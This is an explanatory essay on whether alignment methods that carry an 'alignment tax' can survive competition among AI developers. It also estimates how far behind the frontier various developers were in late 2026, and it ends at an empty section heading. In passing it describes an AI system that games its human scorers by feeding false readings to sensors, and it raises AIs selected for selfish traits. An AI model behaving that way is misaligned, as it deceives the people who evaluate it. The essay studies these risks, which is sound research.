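# The selection-pressure argument that uncompetitive alignment methods are not real solutions

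## What does it mean for an alignment method to be competitive?

AI alignment is the work of making artificial intelligence systems do what the people who build and use them intend. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023), a paper for institutions that support this work, defines alignment as the extent to which a system acts as its developer intended. In an interview with Filan (2021), Paul Christiano, who once ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, gave a slightly looser definition: an aligned AI is trying to do what you want it to do. Such a system can still fail. An alignment method is any way of training, checking or limiting a system to make it aligned. A system built without one may pursue goals that nobody meant to give it, which is a different problem from a person using an obedient system to do harm.

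Alignment methods have drawbacks, such as slowing work down. Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, to read invoices, write to suppliers and place orders. One simple safeguard is to have an employee approve every action before it takes effect. If the agent takes 400 actions in an hour and the employee needs thirty seconds to check each one, reviewing that hour of work takes three hours and twenty minutes. A competitor that lets its agent act unchecked would finish the same work much sooner.

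The extra wages and delay here are an alignment tax. The tax can also be extra computing power or worse performance on some tasks. The LessWrong forum's entry *Alignment tax* describes two extremes. With no tax, aligning a system takes no extra resources and loses no performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version. With the maximum tax, aligning a system makes it useless, so the choice is between an unaligned AI and none. According to the entry, the real tax is probably somewhere in between.

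An alignment method is competitive if its users lose little or nothing to rivals who skip it. The most important rivals are frontier developers, organizations that can build AI about as capable as the best in existence, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Some researchers hold that an uncompetitive method is not a real solution, because markets, wars and copying will eventually favor those who don't use it. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* summarizes this selection argument by saying that a lab that takes on a large alignment tax loses out to one that doesn't. Christiano's original case for competitive methods, however, did not rest on selection alone.

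### Christiano's demand

On 6 February 2017 Christiano published a blog post asking alignment researchers to look for methods that are secure, scalable and competitive. A secure method works even under adversarial conditions. A scalable one keeps working as the underlying machine learning becomes much more powerful. A competitive one produces systems as efficient and capable as the best that anyone could build by any means. Christiano pointed out that you can always avoid unsafe AI by building a spreadsheet instead, so what matters is how much you give up. Without a requirement like competitiveness, the safest proposal would always be to build something useless.

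Christiano wrote that a competitive method cannot require extra engineering for each new field of use, need much more data or computation, or restrict which techniques a developer may use. The post also contains a more precise test. Let R be everything that goes into building and running an AI system, and let A(R) be the part that goes to alignment, counting both research and the overhead of running the finished system. Christiano would call a method a success if A(R)/R shrinks toward zero as systems grow more powerful, which means that A is sublinear in R. If A grew as the square root of R, for example, a project of 100 units would devote 10 of them to alignment, or 10%, while a project of 10,000 units would devote 100, or 1%.

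Having an employee approve every action fails this test. Reviewing twice as many actions takes twice as long, so the share stays the same or, more likely, rises, because a more capable agent takes actions that are harder to check.

The 2017 test is stricter than the standard in Christiano's earlier Arbital essay, *Scalable AI control*, which said a method would "seem great" if it made future systems 1% harder to deploy or needed a constant amount of work. A constant amount of work passes the 2017 test because its share of the total shrinks as the total grows, while a 1% penalty fails because it stays at 1%. Yet it is hard to imagine a 1% penalty putting a developer out of business. Christiano worded the test as a sufficient condition for success, and it makes more sense as a target for researchers than as an estimate of the point where a developer starts to lose.

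Whether an alignment method is competitive depends on what it is compared with. *Scalable AI control* (Christiano, 2017), a set of slides from January of that year with the same title as the essay, compares a "benchmark AI" with its "aligned analog". The benchmark is whatever AI system works, built from the ingredients available at the time. The analog must be aligned, and it must stay nearly as efficient as the benchmark even as the ingredients improve. Each possible benchmark therefore sets a separate problem.

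In March 2018 Christiano worked through one such benchmark, based on AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by searching ahead through possible moves. One model learns to predict what the system will observe after each action. People score sequences of actions along with their predicted results, and another model learns to predict those scores. The system then searches for the sequence with the highest predicted score. Christiano thought it plausible that with very powerful networks such a system could decisively outcompete humans, but also thought it unsafe. The search finds whatever looks good to the people doing the scoring, and feeding false readings to the sensors may be the easiest way to look good. A researcher could remove the danger by forbidding long searches, but the system gets its strength from them. The goal is to build a system that performs nearly as well without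 doing anything terrible. Christiano wrote that the further the safe version falls short, the stronger the pressure on everyone to give up on aligned AI and take their chances.

A commenter asked Christiano what exactly this requires. He answered that each line of AI research needs a general recipe for turning its hardware, model designs and training algorithms into a harmless AI that can compete with whatever that line of research would have produced. The commenter objected that two lines of research might each have a recipe while their combination had none, so one would have to treat the whole world's AI research as a single project. Christiano proposed getting technique A working, then B, then A and B together, guided by guesses about which combinations people would really deploy. That is a reasonable way to organize research, but it means that the benchmark keeps changing and alignment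 researchers have to guess how.

### Two reasons, only one of them about selection

One of Christiano's reasons for insisting on full competitiveness is that it is fairly easy to tell whether a method could plausibly be competitive, but very hard to tell how uncompetitive an uncompetitive method will turn out to be. A proposal that forbids some technique X, for example, will clearly make a system less valuable if X proves useful. Nobody can say in advance whether the system will lose 2% of its value or most of it, and a researcher who is fond of the proposal will tend to guess low. Requiring full competitiveness removes the temptation to underestimate the loss. Christiano added that a method that works with every technique we can foresee is also more likely to work with the ones we can't.

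This reason needs no rivals. A single developer with the whole field to itself could still misjudge what a safety method would cost.

The other reason is coordination. One developer adopting an uncompetitive method doesn't solve the problem because, Christiano argued, the most efficient systems will by default come from whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe. Regulation could prevent this, but it is hard to enforce even within one country, and a country that holds back its own AI industry risks being overtaken by a less careful one. This is an early form of the selection argument. Showing that governments can hold every developer to the same standard would answer this argument, but not the point about foresight.

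Christiano's version is also milder than the slogan that an uncompetitive method is no solution. He grants that society will be able and willing to accept some sacrifice for reliable alignment, though a larger sacrifice makes coordination harder. The January slides describe a similar tradeoff. If the aligned analog falls short, developers have an incentive to "skimp" and unaligned AI grows in influence. This leaves a legal and political problem whose difficulty depends on how close the researchers came to a competitive method. On this account, a method with a 5% tax is worth much more than one with a 50% tax, even if neither is competitive.

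In Arbital's *Scalable AI control*, Christiano guessed that doing nothing special would be enough for the AI progress that actually occurs. He studied the worse cases as a hedge. In the 2017 post, he replied to readers who found the demands too strict that nobody had yet shown them to be impossible, and that if they are, it would help to know exactly why.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), most of them at DeepMind, soon made the same demand in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They wanted an alignment method to be scalable, economical and pragmatic. Economical meant that training aligned agents should bring no drawbacks in cost or performance, and the only reason they gave was to "defuse incentives for the creation of unaligned agents". They thus kept the coordination reason but left out the point about foresight. They also dropped security against the worst case, because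 pragmatic meant aiming for a minimal product that works well enough in practice. In their own proposal for a cheaper method, people judge some of what an agent does, a model learns to predict their judgments, and that model supplies the feedback from then on. This would remove most of the reading from the purchasing clerk's job, provided the model has learned to judge correctly.

### Hubinger's two kinds of competitiveness

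Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, called competitiveness "a bit of a murky concept" and split it into two criteria for comparing very different proposals. A method has training competitiveness if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the method to build a system without completely losing that lead. It has performance competitiveness if the finished system would do the jobs for which people want advanced AI.

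A method can be competitive on training cost but not on performance, or the reverse. Having an employee approve every action adds nothing to the cost of training, but it makes the system useless for any job that needs a response within a second. An extra year of testing before release raises the cost of development without making the system less useful. Hubinger considers both criteria for imitative amplification, in which a model learns to imitate a person who answers questions with the model's help, and the cycle then repeats with the improved model. Hubinger thought this training would probably be competitive for highly intellectual work such as general decision-making, but probably not for fine motor control. Hubinger also worried about performance, because in the limit the method imitates a huge tree of people consulting one another, and the model will fall short if hard problems need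 flashes of insight that no such tree can reproduce.

The training test is much weaker than Christiano's. If a team is twelve months ahead of its nearest rival, a method that adds nine months to development passes because the team still finishes three months ahead. It passes even though the delay is far from zero and shows no sign of shrinking. The same method fails for a team with a six-month lead. The result therefore depends on how far ahead the leader is, which is a fact about the industry and can change from one year to the next. The test also covers only one generation of systems. If the next generation needs another nine months of safety work, the remaining three-month lead won't be enough.

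An alignment method might need to be competitive for only one round to serve Hubinger's purposes. Hubinger wanted competitive proposals because doing nothing is safe in itself but leaves the world as dangerous as before. A safe advanced system could show others how to build one, help with further alignment research, or give its owners a large enough advantage to reduce the risk in some other way. None of these requires the system to stay competitive with reckless rivals forever.

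In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith later named the two ends of this range. "Fully competitive safety" means being able to keep pace with even extremely incautious actors, all the way up to the most powerful AI that anyone could build. "Adequately competitive safety" means a tax low enough, given the actual competition, that humans do not lose control of AI. Carlsmith considers the second enough, though whether he is right depends on how fierce the competition is.

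### Where "alignment tax" comes from

The term "alignment tax" is newer than the demand that alignment methods be competitive. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to a talk Christiano gave at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement, and dates the talk to 29 August 2019. Christiano described the tax as the cost "that I incur if I insist on alignment" and credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* also credits Yudkowsky with the idea, and Christiano with making the term popular.

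Yudkowsky had estimated the alignment tax in time. In an essay that the Effective Altruism Forum's *Alignment tax* dates to 22 February 2017, sixteen days after Christiano's post, Yudkowsky compared two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One cuts every possible corner. The other hurries where it can, but takes enough care to keep its chance of success above 25%. Yudkowsky claimed that the careful project would normally need at least 50% more time or two more years, whichever is less. If the reckless project takes two years, the careful one takes at least three; if it takes six, at least eight. The essay supported this mostly by analogy, for instance to NASA, which has produced nearly bug-free code for some projects at a hundred times the usual cost per line. Such cases make a sizable tax believable, but they are weak evidence of its size for AI.

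Christiano's talk organized a plan of work around the tax. We can find ways to pay it, by making companies and governments willing to bear it, or reduce it through technical research. A comment under *AI alignment landscape*, Christiano's own post about the talk, places part of AI policy on the paying side, since better coordination makes a given tax easier to pay. The search for competitive methods belongs wholly to the reducing side. The claim that only competitive methods count therefore depends on a prediction that the world will not keep paying the tax.

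Machine learning researchers then used "alignment tax" in a narrower sense. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) used it for the drop in a language model's test scores after an alignment step, which they found to be negligible for large models. Wiktionary also defines the term as a loss of capabilities. This narrow sense is easier to measure, but it leaves out wages and delay. A method that doesn't lower any test score can still set a developer back six months. The worry about rivals remained, however. Wiktionary quotes a 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions, in which Ouyang and colleagues wanted to avoid an alignment tax because it encourages people to use models that are unaligned but more capable.

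## How does the argument run from competition to "not a real solution"?

The selection argument has six steps from competition between developers to the conclusion that an uncompetitive method is not a real solution, and all six have to be true.

1. The alignment method costs something. This is false if the method is free, or if it makes the system so much more useful that developers would want it anyway.
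2. Several developers can build comparable systems. This is false if one developer is so far ahead that it can pay the tax and still have no serious rival.
3. At least one developer will skip the method, and nothing enforceable will stop it. This is false if governments can detect and punish skipping, or if every developer fears its own systems enough to use the method voluntarily.
4. Skipping the method brings a net advantage, even after the skipper's own losses from unsafe behavior. This is false if accidents, lawsuits and lost customers cost more than the method does.
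5. The advantage lasts long enough for unsafe systems to dominate. This is false if researchers make the method cheap in time, or if a new law or a frightening accident ends the contest early.
6. A method that the dominant systems don't use cannot prevent the harm. This is false if a minority of aligned systems can protect everyone, for example by finding dangerous systems and shutting them down.

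It is easy to leave out step 6, but without it the argument shows only that careful developers will end up in the minority.

Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* applies this kind of reasoning to the safety proposal to build only "tool" AIs, which cannot act directly on the outside world. Branwen argues that agents will be more intelligent and better at getting things done, so people who use agents will outcompete people who stick to tools, making a world that relied on tools alone unstable. This is a good reason to think that a ban on agents would give up a lot of capability. It doesn't show that unsafe agents beat safe ones, because a developer can build an agent and also do the work of aligning it.

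The same caution applies to an economic analysis by RAND, a policy research organization. In its "Agent World" scenario, economies grow nearly four times larger by 2045 than in the comparison scenario. But the analysts assumed developers had already solved the alignment problem, so their figure measures the economic gain from autonomy, which aligned agents would also produce.

Step 4 is about the net advantage, which can be much smaller than the tax. In the previous section's example, a company's employees approve everything its purchasing agent does. A competitor that skips this review might save $200,000 a year in wages. If its agent pays $250,000 a year to people who send forged invoices, the competitor is $50,000 a year worse off than the careful company. If the agent's mistakes instead cost suppliers $250,000, and the suppliers never find out why, the competitor keeps the whole $200,000.

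Economists call the suppliers' loss an externality, a harm that falls on people other than the seller and the buyer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that competition doesn't always reduce safety, since liability, coordination and the benefits of a reliable product can change the outcome. Step 4 therefore depends on how much of an unsafe system's harm the developer bears, rather than on the total harm.

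Step 3 can fail even where there is no law. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that must decide whether to deploy a risky technology before they know how to make it safe. In the model, when the rivals are only moderately hostile or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state holds back out of self-interest unless it catches up with the leader.

### Older versions of the argument

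The general idea predates the debate about alignment methods. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a future in which minds can copy and redesign themselves. Some spend part of their resources on the things that make life worthwhile, but those that spend everything on growth eventually crowd them out. Bostrom argued that under certain conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changes which traits are advantageous. Such a policy would make step 3 of the argument false.

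Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) collected fourteen examples of people or animals trapped by competition, from arms races to cancer. In one, rats multiply on an island until food runs short. One sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food, fewer of its members starve, and after some generations no rat makes art. Alexander listed four things that limit this kind of competition: spare resources, physical limits, coordination, and the fact that companies and politicians partly succeed by giving people what they want. He expected technology to weaken most of these and doubted that coordination would keep up.

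Step 4 could fail if customers want safe products, and step 3 could fail if there is coordination. Spare resources help less than they seem to, because they keep a careful developer in business but don't stop its market share from shrinking, which can happen even while it prospers.

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a blog post replying to the essay, calls it too pessimistic because it seems to assume that people are 100% selfish, when niceness could win even if they were 95% selfish. A little generosity does help if it leads people to make agreements and keep them. But it doesn't help a careful developer whose rivals are growing faster, because the developer falls behind just as quickly whether it accepts the disadvantage out of kindness or fear.

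Carlsmith made a different criticism in a 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*. He said that Alexander's essay doesn't adequately separate two problems. One is like an arms race, where both countries would prefer smaller arsenals, so an agreement would benefit both. The other is that some competitors may have an advantage because of what they want. Carlsmith's example is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume as fast as possible, so you can't persuade it to slow down for everyone's benefit.

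A developer that skips an alignment method is usually like a country in an arms race. It gains nothing from losing control of its system, so it might well sign an agreement if it trusted its rivals to comply. A developer that thinks the danger is imaginary is harder to deal with, because it sees only drawbacks in the agreement.

Carlsmith also pointed out that an aligned agent would still have some competitive disadvantages even if the method used to align it added none. Suppose a company tells its purchasing agent never to lie to suppliers, and the agent obeys. It may pay higher prices than a rival's agent that bluffs about competing offers. Better alignment methods won't reduce this expense, because it comes from being honest. Only the disadvantages of getting the agent to do as it is told belong in step 1.

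### Firms, states and AI systems

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes competitive pressure on companies, militaries and AI systems themselves. The six steps could apply to any of these, but "losing" means something different for each.

Firms compete for customers and capital, so a careful firm whose product is late or expensive loses sales. Investors may then move their money to its rivals, which leaves it with less to spend on the next system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that firms investing heavily in risk mitigation "may face competitive disadvantages". The size of the disadvantage depends on the buyers and on whether the firm has other income, such as a profitable search engine that can support a slow AI division for years.

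States compete for power, but because wars are rare, a state can keep a preference that weakens it for a long time, then may suffer the consequences all at once. Allan Dafoe, Google DeepMind's director of frontier safety and governance, gave Japan as an example in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization. In Dafoe's telling, Japan's Tokugawa rulers brought the country's gunmakers together and paid them not to make guns, and the country lived without modern weapons for about 200 years. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannons and demanded trade. Fifteen years of upheaval followed, after which a new government began learning everything it could from the West. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that Japan could hold out so long only because it was an island. AI developers have no comparable protection from one another.

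AI systems compete to be used and copied. If users prefer a less cautious model, its developer will run more copies of it and probably build the next model on the same design. The cautious model disappears, even though no company or country has lost anything. This could happen within a single firm if it keeps whichever of its models sells best. Hendrycks and colleagues go further and suggest that natural selection among AIs may favor selfish traits.

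These pressures can conflict. Customers might prefer a fast but slightly unreliable assistant, while an army might refuse to buy anything its officers can't control. A government can also keep a careful company in business after its customers have left. Someone who says competition favors unsafe AI should therefore say which kind they mean.

### Giving up without failing

The selection argument holds even if no careful developer goes bankrupt, as long as they drop the alignment method when it starts to make them less competitive. Japan, similarly, survived after 1853 but gave up the isolation policy that had made it weak.

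Organizations often change course before they lose a war or a market, because they can imagine losing. Dafoe compares this to testing a wing in a wind tunnel, which lets engineers find out which wings work without crashing a series of airplanes. For example, a company's board might cancel a year of safety testing because of a forecast about what its competitors will do.

Whether developers drop a method under pressure therefore depends on what they believe about step 4. A board that wrongly thinks skipping the method would be profitable may skip it. So when a company abandons a safety measure, that is good evidence that it felt pressure but weaker evidence that the measure was uncompetitive. The pressure is probably strongest on whoever is losing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in the race were more likely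 to choose the unsafe option.

Motives matter a great deal here, unlike in a contest decided by growth alone. A founder who would rather come second than build something dangerous can hold out for as long as the money lasts. Nintil's point about generosity is stronger in this case, because a little generosity may be enough to stop a board from giving up over a small disadvantage.

### How a small handicap adds up

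Suppose that no careful developer gives up, but each grows a little more slowly than its rivals. Let x be the careful developers' share of the total, measured in revenue, computing power or anything else that grows. The ratio of careful to careless is then x/(1 − x). If the careless developers grow by a factor of e^g in each period and the careful ones by e^(g − s), the ratio is multiplied by e^(−s), so ln(x/(1 − x)) falls by s per period. The common growth rate g cancels, so this result doesn't depend on how fast the industry grows.

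Suppose two rival developers start out the same size. One doubles in size every period, while the careful one grows by 90%, so the handicap s is ln(2/1.9), or about 0.051. The careful developer's share falls from 50% to about 37% after 10 periods, to 10% after about 43, and to 1% after about 90. Its employees might reasonably think it was doing very well, because it keeps growing throughout. After 10 periods it is about 613 times its original size, while its rival is 1,024 times its own original size.

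A one-off cost reduces the careful developer's share only once. If a safety project leaves the developer 10% smaller but growing as fast as its rival from then on, its share drops from 50% to about 47% and stays there. An alignment tax leads to displacement only if it keeps slowing growth. An expense paid out of dividends, rather than out of the money for the next system, may not slow growth at all.

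The calculation must also include the careless developer's own losses. If it loses 5% of its size to accidents and departing customers in each period, it multiplies by 1.9 instead of 2, and the shares stop changing. If it loses 10%, it multiplies by 1.8, and the careful developer's share starts to grow. Step 4 is therefore the claim that s is greater than zero after subtracting these losses.

The handicap can also change over time. If s starts at 0.051 but halves every 10 periods because researchers keep improving the method, the careful share levels off at about 26%. Step 5 then fails, even though the handicap never reaches zero. The handicap can also grow. A larger company may be able to buy chips at lower prices or collect more data, which would make it harder for a company that has fallen behind to keep up. The equation shows the effect of a given handicap, but it doesn't give the size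 of the real one or the length of a period.

Developers dropping their alignment methods can change the shares much faster than growth does. If two of four equal-sized developers are careful and one of those two drops its alignment method, the careful share immediately falls from 50% to 25%. With a handicap of 0.051, growth alone would take about 21 periods to do the same. Because AI has only a handful of frontier developers, one developer's decision could change the shares more than years of slightly slower growth.

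### One reckless developer may be enough

In the argument so far, unsafe systems cause harm by outcompeting aligned ones. The weakest-link argument is that even if 99% of the world's AI systems are aligned and will stay that way, the world is still in danger if a single unsafe system can cause a catastrophe that the others can't prevent. People easily confuse this with the displacement argument, since both begin with a developer who skips the alignment method.

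Hendrycks and colleagues use weakest-link reasoning when they discuss misuse. One research team might release an AI system that is good at biology because the team expects the benefits to outweigh the risks. If the team is wrong and someone uses the system to make a weapon, the harm happens even if every other team would have kept the system private, so the least risk-averse group has decided for everyone. The same could happen with a system that pursues goals nobody intended.

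*Summary of "AGI Ruin"*, a condensed version of an essay by Yudkowsky, gives a similar reason why restraint by a few developers won't be enough. If some organizations refuse to build artificial general intelligence, others still can, and even many refusals would only slow progress. The leading organization will be able to build it first, but weaker ones will follow. The leader may not have much time to solve the alignment problem before they do. The weaker organizations don't have to overtake the leader, or even make a profit, for this to happen.

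The two arguments depend on different steps:

| Step | Displacement | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The method costs something | Needed | Not needed, since someone may skip even a free method |
| 2. Several developers can build comparable systems | Needed | Needs only one other developer able to build a dangerous system, even if it is far behind |
| 3. Someone skips the method and nothing stops them | Needed | Needed |
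| 4. Skipping brings a net advantage | Needed | Not needed |
| 5. The advantage lasts until unsafe systems dominate | Needed | Not needed |
| 6. A method that the dominant systems don't use cannot prevent the harm | Needed | Needs a stronger claim, that aligned systems cannot stop even one unsafe system |

Evidence that customers punish unsafe products counts heavily against displacement but less against the weakest-link argument, because a company can cause a catastrophe before it goes bankrupt. However, the weakest-link argument depends on much stronger assumptions about the danger. One badly behaved purchasing agent won't end civilization, and a slightly more capable one probably won't either. Proponents need to explain how a single system could do so much harm while a much larger number of aligned systems, perhaps with better hardware, failed to stop it.

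A competitive alignment method answers the displacement argument, because developers who use it no longer fall behind. It answers the weakest-link argument only if everyone adopts it. Removing a method's competitive disadvantage removes one reason for skipping it, but people skip even precautions with no drawbacks because they are in a hurry, have never heard of them or don't believe in the danger. Somebody still has to find every developer who hasn't adopted the method and persuade or compel them to use it.

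An alignment method can be very valuable even if it is expensive and not every developer adopts it. Suppose ten developers each run an unsafe system, and each system has an independent 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe within ten years is about 63%. If nine of the ten adopt a method that works perfectly, the chance falls to about 10%. That is still far too high, and it would be higher if the remaining developer became more reckless once it had less competition.

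## How many developers are at the AI frontier, and how quickly do others catch up?

The number of developers in that example, ten, is close to the real one. In early December 2026, about ten organizations had released a model no more than a year behind the best public one. Only about four were within three months of it, and two of those were tied for best. Step 2 of the selection argument requires that several developers can build comparable systems, and whether they can depends on how large a gap counts as comparable.

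### From scores to months

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The record score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the current record of 174 on 9 November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon joined it at the top, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a score of 166 in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

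Dividing Google's eight-point gap by the usual rate of progress puts Google about seven months behind. Counting from when a public model first reached 166 puts it only three months behind, since Claude Fable 5.1 did so at the start of September.

Matching dates shows how long ago the leaders had Google's current score, while dividing by the trend estimates how long Google will need to reach the leaders' current score. The results differ because Fable 5.2 beat the previous record by five points in about two months, a gain that would normally take more than four. The forward estimate is more relevant to selection, but it assumes that a follower improves at the usual pace. Some improve faster, such as Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, which gained nearly 17 points between July 2025 and July 2026.

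*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares when models reached the same score on a different scale, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

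Combining these figures gives the following counts.

| Gap to the best public model, early December 2026 | Developers, matching dates | Count | Count when dividing by the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 3 months or less | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Moonshot | 4 | 2 |
| About 6 months or less | The same four and Amazon | 5 | 2 |
| About 12 months or less | The same five, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, SpaceXAI and Z.ai | 10 | 5 |

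The last column assumes that Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo would match the same Claude models on Epoch's scale as on the other scale. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and SpaceXAI are in the bottom row because their August scores from Epoch were all 155 or 156, a level the best public models had passed in February and March. Z.ai is there because of its results on cybersecurity tests.

Meta may belong higher. Artificial Analysis (2026), which uses its own set of tests, ranked it third in September, followed by SpaceXAI, Moonshot, Z.ai and Google. Google has since released Gemini 4 Argon, so the order below the top two can change within weeks.

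None of these lags is accurate to the month. Epoch's 90% interval for Kimi K3, Moonshot's July model, runs from 154.7 to 159.7, a range equal to more than four months of ordinary progress. Scores also change after release. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September model, scored 166 points in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and 169 by late October. Lee found that Astra led in mathematics while Claude Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, so which model ranks first depends on the kind of work.

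It is not clear that open-weight models are catching up. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found a slightly larger average gap than the three months Epoch measured in October 2025. In cybersecurity, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a lag of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from a lag of six to ten months. By autumn, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) put the lag near the top of AISI's four-to-seven-month range. The gap shrinks when a good open model comes out and grows again when a closed one does. For most of the past two years it has been between two and seven months.

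### How capabilities spread

Published research lets anyone with enough computing power repeat a result. Even an announcement that omits the method helps rivals, because it shows them which approach is worth funding. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, in September 2024 and kept most of the training method secret. By Epoch's list, DeepSeek and Google had their own reasoning models in January 2025 and Anthropic had one in February, so three rivals had copied the idea within five and a half months. DeepSeek also published its method and weights.

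Researchers who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them, including which experiments failed. Nobody has a good measure of how much time this saves, but the progress of Thinking Machines, which former OpenAI staff founded in early 2025, gives some idea. Its Inkling-Small model scored 150.2 on Epoch's index in July 2026, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5 eleven months earlier. Less than two years after its founding, the company was therefore about a year behind OpenAI, although it could also learn from published papers and other developers' open models.

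A follower can also use distillation, which means sending a rival's stronger model many questions, keeping the good answers, and training its own model to produce similar ones. This is much easier than discovering how to produce such answers, and it requires only an ordinary customer account. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed most of these exchanges to MiniMax, whose best model in Epoch's August data was nearly ten points behind Moonshot's, so the amount of copied text evidently doesn't determine how far a follower gets. Distillation is also better for catching up than for overtaking, because the follower can learn little from the stronger model's answers that the stronger model can't already do.

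Open weights are the fastest legal way to catch up. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, others can match that model as soon as they download them, so the main delay comes before publication. By Raschka's count, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the best closed model when its weights came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. But running a model can be harder than downloading it. According to Kimi's announcement, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which is far too many for a personal computer, so most users will rent the hardware.

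Theft would have the same effect without the developer's consent. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer in a little over six hours. There is no meaningful rate of theft to report, because a successful thief has every reason to keep quiet. A single theft would nearly erase a lead of any length, though the thief would still have to learn how to build the next model.

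Finally, reaching a fixed level of capability takes less compute over time. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-5, released in August 2025, took about 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Less than six months later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two points of it with about 5.8 × 10²⁴, roughly an eleventh as many. Epoch labels the GPT-5 figure speculative, but even if it is three times too high, Kimi K2.5 took only about a quarter as many operations. Running a model of a given quality also gets cheaper. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology.

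These routes mostly help followers match what another developer has already achieved. That is enough to keep a leader from staying far ahead, but a follower that wants to take the lead has to do original work, which requires people, money and a great many chips.

### What holds followers back

The final training run is a smaller obstacle than people often assume. Suppose a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10²⁶ operations then costs about $140 million. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less compute than that, according to *Welcome to December 6, 2026* (Wissner-Gross, 2026). On the same assumptions, Kimi K2.5's run would have cost about $8 million. These figures exclude salaries, data, the chips that serve customers, and the experiments that come before the final run. A developer trying something new needs more of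 those experiments than one repeating something known to work.

Access to chips is much less equal. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. New capacity doubles every nine months, so a developer that buys the same amount each quarter sees its share of new capacity halve over that period. This limits how many organizations can stay near the top, and particularly disadvantages Chinese developers. But it does little to produce a single leader, because several American companies share the 72%.

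American export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China to preserve this imbalance, but some chips still get through. Stewart described trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. According to Linford (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang concedes chips reached China, on the record*, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, acknowledged reports of smuggling under oath after a denial in 2025. Lawmakers want to write chip restrictions into the annual defense bill. It is hard to tell how much the controls have lengthened China's lag, since nobody can observe what Moonshot would have built with more chips, but they clearly haven't kept Moonshot from coming within a few months of the best public models.

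### Models that stay inside the company

All the lags so far compare public models, but developers also have unreleased ones. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) describes a research system that used an unreleased Anthropic model to prove a quantum conjecture from 2008.

Public scores are a poor guide to who is ahead because developers may hold models back before releasing them. The real lag is the public lag plus the time the leader held its model back, minus the time the follower held back its matching model. Wissner-Gross passed on an outsider's estimate that Anthropic's internal models are about 1.7 months, or 52 days, ahead of its public ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. On that estimate, the real lag was about 116 days if Moonshot released the model as soon as it was ready, or 64 days if Moonshot also waited 52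 days.

The estimate of 1.7 months is rough, because at the usual pace it would amount to only two points on Epoch's index, which is within the margin of error of a typical score. Wissner-Gross also describes another outsider, who used data Anthropic and OpenAI had published about their training runs to estimate that Anthropic was two months ahead, even though the companies' public models are level. A third outsider compared an internal Claude model with Fable 5.2 and did not expect China to catch up until late 2027, a much longer lag than the public scores suggest.

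A careful developer can look slower than it is. If a company finishes a model in June and tests it until December, the public record will show a six-month lag unrelated to the company's ability. The company can also use the model for its own research during those months, so it loses sales but perhaps not much of its technical lead.

Keeping models private also blocks some of the ways rivals catch up. Outsiders can't distill a model they can't query, and they may not know which of its techniques worked. They can still get that knowledge from staff or through theft. If the leading companies stop releasing their best models, the gap between public models could shrink even while the actual gap between developers grows.

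### Safety methods that anyone can remove

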